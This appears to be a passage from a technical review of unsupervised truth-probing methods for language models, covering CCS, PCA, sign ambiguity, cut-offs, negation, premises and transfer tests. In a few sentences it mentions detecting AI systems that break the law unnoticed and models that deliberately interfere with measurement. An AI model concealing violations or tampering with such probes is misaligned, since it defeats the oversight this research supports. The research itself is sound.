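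Accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B were:

| Distractor and method | Ordinary normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Random word, CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |

Three of the four gains are large or very large, but PCA hardly improved when the distractor was Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation usually helped on five other models, with smaller gains for Alice's opinion than for random words. On Phi-2, it made the results with Alice's opinion worse. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion was less of a distraction on their models than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On CommonClaim, cluster normalisation changed accuracy by at most one point and did not reduce the differences between prompts.

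The method is safe only if the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues state this assumption and say that it seems to hold in practice, but it is doubtful for film reviews. Both texts in a pair contain the whole review, so their average probably represents whether the review is positive, which is the answer to the question. If the clusters followed sentiment, each would contain only one answer, and centring would remove the truth signal. Accuracy was high, so this was probably not a major problem here, perhaps because the planted distractors were more prominent than sentiment, but it could be on another dataset.

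For cluster normalisation to work, the distractor must also be prominent enough to form clusters. The method therefore does not help distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge.

### Checks before trusting a direction

None of this work provides a test for whether a direction represents the model's own view, but researchers can rule out many simpler explanations. Canavan and colleagues have since run tests with salient features other than truth. Some of the checks below require a small set of questions with known answers.

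1. **Plant a random word.** Add one of two irrelevant words to both texts of each pair, refit the direction, and see whether it predicts the word. Then move the word further from the token being read, to find out how strong a distractor has to be before the method fails.
2. **Plant an opinion.** Include a character who is often wrong, and measure accuracy against both the facts and the character's view. Use some prompts in which the opinion doesn't repeat the answer word.
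3. **Compare many runs.** Fit CCS from about 50 starting points and check how often the runs agree, allowing for reversed signs. Two groups of runs that agree internally but not with each other suggest that two features are competing. This check requires no labels.
4. **Change the prompt.** Try several reasonable wordings and compare the unsupervised accuracy with the supervised ceiling for each. If only the unsupervised accuracy changes, the wording is probably affecting how prominent truth is rather than how much information is available.
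5. **Look for distractors nobody planted.** Compare the scores with text length, topic and wording. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of questions that happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". Measure accuracy separately for each group, because a good overall figure can conceal a topic on which the direction is consistently wrong.
6. **Refit after cluster normalisation.** If many answers change, read some questions from each cluster to find out what separates them. Check that every cluster contains questions with both answers before preferring the new direction.

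## Turning scores into answers on realistic data

A fitted direction gives every question a score. Turning that score into an answer requires deciding which end of the direction means "true", where to put the cut-off, and how much confidence a high score deserves. These decisions seem minor on standard benchmarks, where researchers know the answers and usually balance the true and false ones. They are harder on realistic data, where the direction itself may also be worse.

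### Why the sign is missing

Contrast-pair methods rely on the fact that exactly one text in each pair is true. But then exactly one is also false, so the fact still holds if "true" and "false" trade places. In CCS, replacing $\theta$ and $b$ with $-\theta$ and $-b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$. The consistency loss stays the same:

$$\left[(1-p(x^+)) + (1-p(x^-)) - 1\right]^2 = \left[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\right]^2.$$

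The symmetric confidence loss doesn't change either. The original one can, but only because it favours low probabilities, regardless of which text is true. PCA and the eigenproblems also don't identify which text is true.

### Taking the better of two labellings

Burns and colleagues scored each test set twice, taking each end of the direction as "true" in turn, and reported the higher accuracy. Later work, such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, does the same. Picking the higher accuracy requires the correct answers to the test set, so the practice can evaluate a direction but can't answer questions whose answers are unknown.

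It also flatters poor classifiers. Someone who flips a coin for 20 questions is as likely to get 8 right as 12, and this scoring counts both as 12. For an even number of questions $n$, the expected score of a coin-flipper is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

which is 58.8% for 20 questions, 54.0% for 100 and 52.0% for 400. Most of Burns and colleagues' test sets had 400 questions, so this bias could have added about two points at most, and almost nothing where accuracy was far from 50%.

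A more serious problem is that the scoring hides directions that are usually wrong. Suppose a direction tracks popular opinion on a set of common misconceptions and agrees with the truth only 30% of the time. The reported accuracy would be 70%, but a user without labels would have no reason to reverse the direction's answers.

### Using "and" to find the true end

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose the direction puts "Cats are mammals" at one end and "22+59=237" at the other. One must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" is false either way. So the end where this sentence falls is the false end. The same sentence with "or" must be true, which gives a second check.

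The argument works because "and", unlike negation, treats true and false differently. It assumes that the direction already tracks truth or something that follows the same logic. If the direction tracks what Alice believes, the test will identify the end that means "Alice believes this". The test can therefore determine the direction's sign, but not what the direction represents.

If a researcher tests only conjunctions with one true and one false part, all of them are false, and centring them as a separate batch removes the signal. Adding conjunctions of two statements from the same end of the score range avoids this, because some of those are true.

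Bashkansky and colleagues used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Whether the idea works depends on how well a probe handles compound sentences, which *CCS on compound sentences* tested on answers to TruthfulQA questions. The prompts asked whether both of two answers were correct, or whether either was. Probes trained on single answers had these accuracies:

| Test sentences | Llama 2 70B, CCS (%) | Llama 2 70B, random probe (%) | Llama 3 70B, CCS (%) | Llama 3 70B, random probe (%) |
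|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 75.9 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| Two answers with "and" | 74.8 | 58.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Two answers with "or" | 63.8 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 55.1 |

Supervised probes reached about 97% on all three kinds of sentence. The post concludes that CCS probes are unlikely to transfer from simple to compound sentences on Llama 2, but its figures show almost no loss on "and" sentences. Transfer failed mainly in the other direction. Llama 2 probes trained on "and" sentences got only 60.5% on single answers.

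An accuracy of 75% would be enough to find the sign, because that is a single decision based on many sentences. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 sentences would be right more than 99% of the time. But the post doesn't report separate accuracy for conjunctions of one true and one false answer, which the argument depends on. It attributes the poor results for "or" to confusion over whether "or" includes the case where both parts are true. That confusion shouldn't affect the sign test, because an "or" sentence with exactly one true part is true on either reading.

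### Using a few labels

The simplest remedy is to label a few questions and choose the sign that agrees with more of the labels. EleutherAI chose the sign for VINC-S from labelled examples. The number of labels needed depends on the direction's accuracy. If the direction is right 90% of the time, five labelled questions give a 99% chance of choosing the correct sign. At 70% accuracy, 11 questions give a 92% chance and 21 give 97%. At 55%, even 101 questions give only about 84%, but the sign of such a weak direction hardly matters.

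These calculations assume that the labelled questions resemble the ones the user wants answered. Labels on easy questions can determine the direction's sign for hard ones only if the direction means the same thing on both.

According to Laurito and colleagues, the software package CCS-Lib instead avoids the sign ambiguity in its version of CCS with learnable Platt scaling, which replaces a score $s$ with $\sigma(as + c)$ and adjusts $a$ and $c$ to fit known answers. If the direction is the wrong way round, $a$ becomes negative and reverses it. The labels determine the sign. Adjusting $a$ and $c$ with the CCS loss alone would leave the same ambiguity, because $-a$ and $-c$ would fit just as well.

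A small labelled set is the most dependable of these remedies. The conjunction test is useful as a second check, and it is the only remedy that needs no labels.

### Choosing a cut-off

After centring, the usual rule is to answer "Yes" when the Yes text scores higher than the No text. This puts the cut-off at the average pair difference, which is sensible if about half the answers are "Yes".

Suppose instead that 90 of 100 answers are "Yes". Truth contributes 4 to the pair difference when the answer is "Yes" and −4 when it is "No", and the scores are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 2. The average is 3.2, so centring moves the group means to 0.8 and −7.2. About a third of the "Yes" questions now fall below zero, and accuracy is 69%, compared with 90% for answering "Yes" every time. A cut-off of −3.2, halfway between the group means, would give 98%.

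The AUROC is above 0.99 with either cut-off, because the ranking is the same. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee good answers. A user who knows roughly how common each answer is can set the cut-off to match, for example by answering "No" to the lowest-scoring tenth. Otherwise, the safest way to choose the cut-off is to use a few dozen labels.

Centring each new batch on its own averages also makes the answer to a question depend on the other questions in the batch, so the same question could get "Yes" in one batch and "No" in another.

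### Combining the scores of a pair

The answer depends only on which text of the pair scores higher, but ranking questions also requires a measure of how much higher. CCS averages the two probabilities, which can distort the ranking because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. Raw scores of 1 and −1 give an average of 0.73, while 6 and 4 give 0.51, although both pairs differ by 2. Subtracting the raw scores avoids the problem, and Canavan and colleagues do this for all their probes.

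EleutherAI also averages the differences over paraphrases. If wording shifts each score independently, averaging over nine versions cuts that variation to a third. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the versions share.

### Are the scores probabilities?

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers with a probability of 0.8 are right. The CCS loss has no term that rewards calibration. It is lowest when the outputs are close to 0 and 1, whether or not they are right, which supports Fry and colleagues' advice not to treat the outputs as probabilities. Burns and colleagues list calibration as future work.

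Platt scaling can make the probabilities more realistic if labels are available. For example, halving the scores ($a = 0.5$, $c = 0$) gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. But Platt scaling can't correct the order of the scores, and a scale fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. If a direction gives high scores to questions that have no answer, even the best scale for answerable questions won't help.

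### Three complications

Standard benchmarks tend to have no feature more salient than truth, a balanced set of answers and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used Llama 3.1 models before any chat training, and the models gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The experiments on competing features and unbalanced maths data used the version with 8 billion parameters, those on unanswerable questions used the version with 70 billion, and those on computer commands used both. The existing methods they compared were:

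- prompting with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with examples that the model had labelled itself over several rounds (bootstrapping);
- random probes, CCS and contrast-pair PCA;
- an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained on labelled comparisons of numbers and then applied to the harder task.

Supervised probes and prompts with correctly labelled examples served as performance ceilings. The other methods could not use any information about distractors, including which questions had one, or about the balance of answers. The tests still somewhat favoured the unsupervised probes, because labels determined their layer and sign.

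### Competing features

The first experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was better. The researchers then gave one of the two, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

| Added feature | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
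| Extra or altered punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but a professor's opinion, unlike punctuation or tense, is normally good evidence about a maths problem, so it could change the model's own assessment. Part of the loss may then come from a change in what the model represents as true rather than from the method finding the wrong feature. Cluster normalisation, designed for such distractors, did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA here.

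The next dataset, LIAR, contains real political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method can't predict one by tracking the other. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every type of method except ensembles of PCA components.

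Canavan and colleagues found much the same with Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

These results matter more than those with planted distractors, because political leaning and toxicity were already in the texts. They also show that naming the desired feature in the prompt is not enough to select it. However, a model with 8 billion parameters may not encode whether many political statements are correct, so the gap between a method's accuracy and the supervised ceiling is more informative than the accuracy alone.

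### Unbalanced training sets

In another version of the maths task, the share of correct solutions in the training set ranged from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did worse when every solution was correct, as expected from centring, but not when every solution was wrong.

Centring should remove the truth signal in both cases, unless wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they seem than correct solutions vary in how right they seem. If truth contributes −6 to the pair difference for an absurd solution and −1 for a subtle slip, centring leaves plenty of variation along the truth direction. Correct solutions may all be about equally convincing, which would leave very little variation. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a simple test would be to check whether the direction fitted on wrong solutions gives the most obvious mistakes the most extreme scores.

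The second task was to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model did well, and it never used the unbalanced data. The unsupervised methods were already weak on the balanced set, and imbalance often made them worse. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes their weakness on the balanced set partly to salient features such as length.

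### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and others are too hard for the model. A useful method should give these scores near the middle. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured how well each method ranked the maths solutions, and also how much of the spread in scores came from maths:

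$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or −4, equally often | Average 0, variance 1 | 0.94 |
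| 4 or −4, equally often | 4 or −4, equally often | 0.50 |
| Average 3, variance 1 | Average −3, variance 1 | 0.05 |

The first case is the desirable one. In the second, the method gives equally confident scores on politics and maths. In the third, it mainly separates politics from maths.

Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS failed because it separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but classified all politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe trained with a target of 0.5 for political claims did well, so the activations contained the necessary information.

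The CCS objective encourages overconfidence whatever the training data. Its confidence term penalises assigning a probability of 0.5 to both texts, even though that would be the right response to a question without an answer.

### Ensembles

If the most salient direction doesn't represent truth, another one might. Roger (2023) reports in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that many probes at right angles to each other achieve low CCS loss and high accuracy. There are therefore many candidates to combine, but it is hard to tell which one matches the model's beliefs. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from 128 or 256 random probes, or from the same number of principal components, and weighted the members in two ways.

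Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, with a weight of 1 if a probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 if it doesn't. This aligns the probes' signs so that they don't cancel out, but the sign of the whole ensemble remains arbitrary. The method also favours whatever most of the probes track, which may be a distractor.

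The alternative is to weight each probe by its AUROC on an easy labelled dataset:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{(\mathrm{AUROC}_j - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(\mathrm{AUROC}_k - 0.5)/0.1}}.$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but if the other 127 probes are all at chance, it has only 30% of the total weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 gets almost no weight, even though reversing its scores would raise its AUROC to 0.9.

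Ensembles of PCA components avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR but still picked up toxicity on Civil Comments. Scaling every probe's scores to the same variance, to stop high-variance directions from dominating, lowered accuracy when the professor's opinion was present. On the mixed maths and political data, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy examples ranked even the maths solutions poorly.

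### Adding easy labelled examples

Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe by minimising a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard, unlabelled questions and a supervised loss on easy, labelled ones. The unlabelled data are meant to help identify which features matter for the task, and the labels are meant to rule out those unrelated to truth. The labels also help determine the sign.

This sometimes did better than either approach alone, but not reliably. EleutherAI's VINC-S also combines labels with unsupervised objectives, and its supervision term helped somewhat, but no more than its variance term. One reason may be that number comparisons don't involve political leanings or flattering professors. A direction that mixes truth with such a feature can fit the easy labels perfectly and still fail on the hard questions.

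No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. Of those tested, the easy-to-hard probe worked best on very unbalanced data, at least with the larger model, and PCA ensembles are worth trying where a competing feature seems likely. The evidence doesn't support recommending either in general.

### Failures that nobody notices

Failures like these can go unnoticed when nobody can check the answers. One example, from Canavan and colleagues, is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method that scored well on maths benchmarks could track the wrong feature there undetected. The researchers recommend testing methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended application, and warn that real tasks may have difficulties that their own datasets lack.

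Canavan and colleagues did not study methods that retrain the model, consistency conditions more sophisticated than those of CCS, or models that deliberately interfere with the measurement. Their mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and the abrupt change of subject made it easy for some methods to separate the two. They suggest that a rough classifier could rebalance a training set before fitting, but a distractor could mislead that classifier too.

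A user without labels can still look for warning signs, in addition to uneven eigenvalues, disagreement between CCS runs and scores that follow text length or topic. A direction that tracks a character's consistent beliefs could pass all of the following checks, so they can only expose failures:

1. **Count the answers.** If about 1% of cases should be violations and the method reports 40%, the cut-off or the direction is wrong.
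2. **Reword the questions.** Paraphrases should get the same answer, and so should a comparison with its two options in the opposite order.
3. **Join statements with "and".** A conjunction should never be more probable than either of its parts. *CCS on compound sentences* proposes training probes to make its probability equal to the product of the two, but that holds only for independent statements. If two statements always stand or fall together and each has a probability of 0.8, their conjunction also has a probability of 0.8, not 0.64.
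4. **Add questions without answers.** Matters of taste, or questions about invented people, should score near the middle. If they score as high or as low as ordinary questions, a large score is not evidence of knowledge.
5. **Rehearse on a similar task with known answers.** Give it the same imbalance and the same likely distractors as the real data, then fix the layer, cut-off and method before turning to the unlabelled questions.

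## Whether one direction stands for truth across negation, context and topic

A direction that correctly classifies answers to one set of questions may track truth, or it may track something that correlates with truth in that set. Changing the texts can distinguish the two. If the direction tracks truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse its score, putting an unrelated sentence before the statement should leave the score unchanged, and the same direction should work for statements about cities and about sums.

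### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger found, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, that a single CCS probe fitted to all of a model's datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The finding agrees with the transfer results of Burns and colleagues, and suggests that CCS finds something the datasets share.

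Roger then fitted a second CCS probe at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on. Average accuracy fell slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first step lowered it from 92% to 91%. Random probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, but CCS was clearly better. Burns pointed out in reply that going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors.

Removing just one direction, the difference in means, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, which suggests that the twenty probes do not reflect twenty separate truth-like features in the model. Roger also noted that combinations of these probes often work, and including or excluding each of the twenty gives about a million combinations.

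Probes at right angles can detect the same feature, which reconciles the two results. In an example based on a reader's comment, two entries of an activation are noisy copies of the same truth value, $(t + e_1,\ t + e_2)$, where $t$ is 1 or −1 and each error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The two axes are at right angles, and either entry alone gives 98% accuracy, so removing the first hardly matters because the second remains. The diagonal, which averages the two entries, gives 99.8% accuracy, and removing it leaves only $e_1 - e_2$, which is pure noise.

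The drop to 50% isn't specific to language models either. Removing the difference in means gives true and false activations the same average, so linear probes fail on most data. Roger largely agreed, but pointed to exceptions in which outliers distort the averages. Burns raised the more useful question of whether the twenty probes divide the statements in the same way. If they do, it hardly matters which one a researcher uses.

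Roger also added text after the answer, which should not affect whether the answer is correct. UnifiedQA's results barely changed. On GPT-J's last layer, a full stop did no harm, but "That's right!" made CCS much worse. Supervised probes were unaffected, so the information was still in that layer, but CCS no longer found it. CCS was less affected eight layers earlier.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes could handle "not". Following earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained small neural networks with labels on LLaMA 30b's activations. The accuracies, over three layers, were:

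| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, on other topics | Scientific facts | 81–83 |
| Affirmative, on other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37–41 |
| All affirmative ones, plus 550 negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60 |

Accuracy in the second row is worse than guessing. If a probe ignored "not" completely, its accuracy would fall from 82% to about 18%, so these probes ignored it to a large extent. Accuracy in the third row is also poor, even though the training data contained the affirmative version of every test statement.

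CCS is trained without labels, so it cannot overfit to them, but *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary by Levinstein and Herrmann, reports that CCS also failed to generalise in basic ways on the same model. Schouten and Bloem suggest that CCS may have found a feature other than truth.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain the failure on negated statements with two directions instead of one. In simplified form, an activation is

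$$h \approx \bar h + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$, the polarity, is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ tracks whether the whole statement is true. The other direction, $t_P$, tracks whether the claim would be true without "not", as four statements about Paris show:

| Statement | Truth, $\tau$ | Claim without "not", $\tau p$ | Polarity, $p$ |
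|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first two rows, truth and the claim are identical, so a probe trained on affirmative statements cannot separate them. Let $t_G$ and $t_P$ be at right angles, with lengths $a$ and $b$. The true and false affirmative statements then lie at $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$, and the difference in means points along $(a, b)$. "Paris is not in Spain" lies at $(a, -b)$, so its score is proportional to

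$$a^2 - b^2.$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, this is −3 and the probe classifies a true statement as false. If the lengths are equal, the probe does no better than chance, and if $a$ is larger, it classifies the statement correctly.

The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes the algorithm of Bürger et al., which fits one direction to truth labels and another to polarity labels, then combines the two scores. Bürger et al. report 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

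All three cases of the formula seem to occur within a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained labelled linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on other affirmative statements. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false ones above true ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger et al. had analysed, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated and the probe also worked on negated statements.

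Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The early probes were trained on statements without negations, so the paper's description of them as capturing polarity can't be quite right. A simple association between "Paris" and "France" would be enough to produce the inverted scores.

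Schouten and Bloem found the same structure with their difference eigenproblem. For each city, they formed all six pairs of the four statements and combined the differences in one calculation. On held-out cities, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether the claim would be true without "not", and the third by whether they contained "not". Someone has to supply a right and a wrong country for each city but doesn't have to label which is which, since swapping them gives the same six differences apart from their signs.

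A user can tell the three directions apart without truth labels. Adding "not" reverses the truth and polarity scores, and changing the country reverses the truth and claim scores. Only the truth score reverses in both cases, although the user still can't tell which sign means "true".

The geometry also matters for choosing contrast pairs. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" share a claim, so subtracting their activations cancels it. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" differ in both truth and claim, so a direction fitted only to pairs like these could fail on negated statements, as the labelled probes did.

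### Context

What comes before a statement can also make it more or less plausible. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) put premises before answers to school science questions. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" supports the answer that New York's days are shortest in December. They labeled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the text.

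They fitted directions both with and without labels. One of their unsupervised methods, Contrast-Consistent Reflection (CCR), is closely related to the difference eigenproblem. With Llama-2-7b, and with premises present during fitting, the average probabilities were:

| Premise before the answer | CCR, no labels | Logistic regression, labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Supports the answer, described as correct | 0.86 | 0.92 |
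| Supports the answer, described as incorrect | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Contradicts the answer, described as correct | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Contradicts the answer, described as incorrect | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Schouten and colleagues distinguish three kinds of belief that could underlie such scores. A prior belief would not depend on the premise. A conditional belief would treat the text's description of the premise as true, so denying a supporting premise should not make the answer more likely. A marginal belief would depend on the model's own assessment of the premise, so calling the premise "correct" or "incorrect" should make no difference. On this dataset, the scores come closest to conditional belief, so they partly represent what follows from the text, which can differ from what the model would accept without it.

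Directions fitted with labels but without premises still shifted when premises appeared, and the best CCR direction fitted without premises reached only 63% accuracy. No layer gave probes that were both unaffected by the premises and more accurate than chance.

Irrelevant text had a surprisingly large effect on the scores. With CCR, an unrelated premise typically moved the score 0.67 times as far as a relevant one, and a premise of random characters moved it 0.56 times as far. For logistic regression, the figures were 0.58 and 0.52. These figures ignore the direction of the shifts, so the shifts might cancel out over many statements, but they are serious errors for a single statement.

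In a second experiment, the researchers moved Llama-2-13b's activation for an affirmed premise towards "false" and scored the later answer along the same direction. Answers that the premise supported became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and answers that it contradicted became more probable. Directions from CCR and the difference in means had larger effects than those from logistic regression. The model evidently uses something along these directions when it processes later sentences. But the researchers measured the effect with the probe itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own answers would change.

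### Topic and task

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression, difference in means and CCS to fit probes on one set of statements, then tested the probes on other sets. All three methods transferred well, and difference in means did best.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this success the wording alone could explain. The method is to train classifiers on short runs of letters and words from the statements, without using a language model's activations. Their accuracy is a floor that a probe has to beat. On comparisons of numbers, the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested there can show very little. Transfer was a different matter:

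| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Affirmative and negated statements about cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

In the first row, the probe covers 94% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score, since $(0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.94$. The second row is more convincing, because a probe that tracked only whether two words belong together could do well on affirmative translations but would get the negated ones backwards.

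Truth probes transfer less well to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple facts about cities also worked on negations and on conjunctions of two facts, but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information. A probe trained on the two-city version, which the model can solve by comparing two facts, reached only 0.57 on the five-city version.

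Difficulty seems to matter more than topic. A probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city tasks, but did much worse on expressions with two or three operations. The harder statements are also longer, so length may be a confounder.

The prompt mattered too. When the text began with "Is the following correct?", the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. The noisy-copies example shows that this alone doesn't prove they track different features. But probes trained without the question also lost accuracy when it was added, sharply at some layers for simple facts and consistently for counting. When the question was present in both training and testing, though, probes trained on single sums transferred perfectly to simple facts.

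### What labelled probes can say about unsupervised ones

Much of this evidence comes from probes that used labels, a distinction by which *How well do truth probes generalise?* also sorts eight probing methods:

| Test | Labels used to fit the directions |
|---|---|
| Roger's probes at right angles | None |
| Levinstein and Herrmann on negation | Truth, except for CCS |
| Bürger and his co-authors' two directions | Truth and polarity |
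| Schouten and Bloem's four statements | None |
| Schouten and colleagues on premises | Truth, except for CCS and CCR |
| Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests | Truth, except for CCS |
| Poulis and colleagues on layers and tasks | Truth |

When a labelled probe transfers well, a shared direction exists, but an unsupervised method may still find a different one. If a linear probe with plenty of labels can't solve a task on its own training distribution, an unsupervised linear probe is unlikely to solve it either. One of the three-operation arithmetic tests is close to this case, with an AUROC of 0.59. If the labelled probe only fails to transfer from easy questions to hard ones, an unsupervised method may still work, because it can fit a new direction to the hard questions.

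### Measuring coherence with polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned the four-statement idea into a check on CCS. They paired harmful statements, such as stereotypes, with safe opposites, and added "Yes" or "No" to each. Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the CCS probabilities for the safe statement with each answer, and $u_Y$ and $u_N$ those for the harmful one. The two measures are

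$$\mathrm{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_Y - u_N)^2 + (s_N - u_Y)^2\right] \cdot \mathrm{sign}(s_Y - u_Y) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(u_N - s_N),$$

$$\mathrm{CI} = s_Y u_Y + s_N u_N.$$

Polar Consistency (PC) should be close to zero, because accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. It is negative when the two answers imply opposite preferences. The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two cases below come from the paper, and the last two are additional checks:

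| Case | $s_Y$, $s_N$ | $u_Y$, $u_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Uninformative | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 |

A PC near zero therefore means little unless the CI is also low. Even with both measures, labels are needed to tell which statement the probe favours.

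Across 16 models, Sadiekh and colleagues compared ordinary negations with a control in which the meaningless string "ttt" replaced "not". In the larger models, this replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, whereas switching between strict negations and a mixture with rephrased opposites changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. "Not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probes must have responded to more than its presence. However, the analysis covered only layers where accuracy was at least 62.5%, and selecting those layers requires labels. The test also compares harmful statements with safe ones instead of true with false. A direction that tracks how offensive a sentence is could therefore pass, provided the model takes "not" into account.

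### What would make it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue, against some sceptics, that a language model trained only to predict text could still have beliefs, because what a system is trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped them achieve it. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. Whether models do this is an empirical question, but the usual ways of measuring belief don't help answer it. For example, economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but money gives a model no obvious incentive to be accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its output.

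Of the four requirements, accuracy seems the easiest to test, but an accuracy score means little without random-probe and wording-only baselines. Negation and irrelevant premises test coherence. On simple facts, directions from the middle layers handle negation well, but they are far too sensitive to irrelevant text. Context also complicates coherence, because someone can reason correctly from a premise without believing it. A direction whose output changes with the premise may represent what is true within the text.

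Transfer between topics, tasks and prompts tests whether the same direction represents truth in each. If a probe fails to transfer between geography and counting, the model may represent truth differently for the two topics, or it may never have computed the count and so have no belief to detect. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not do this.

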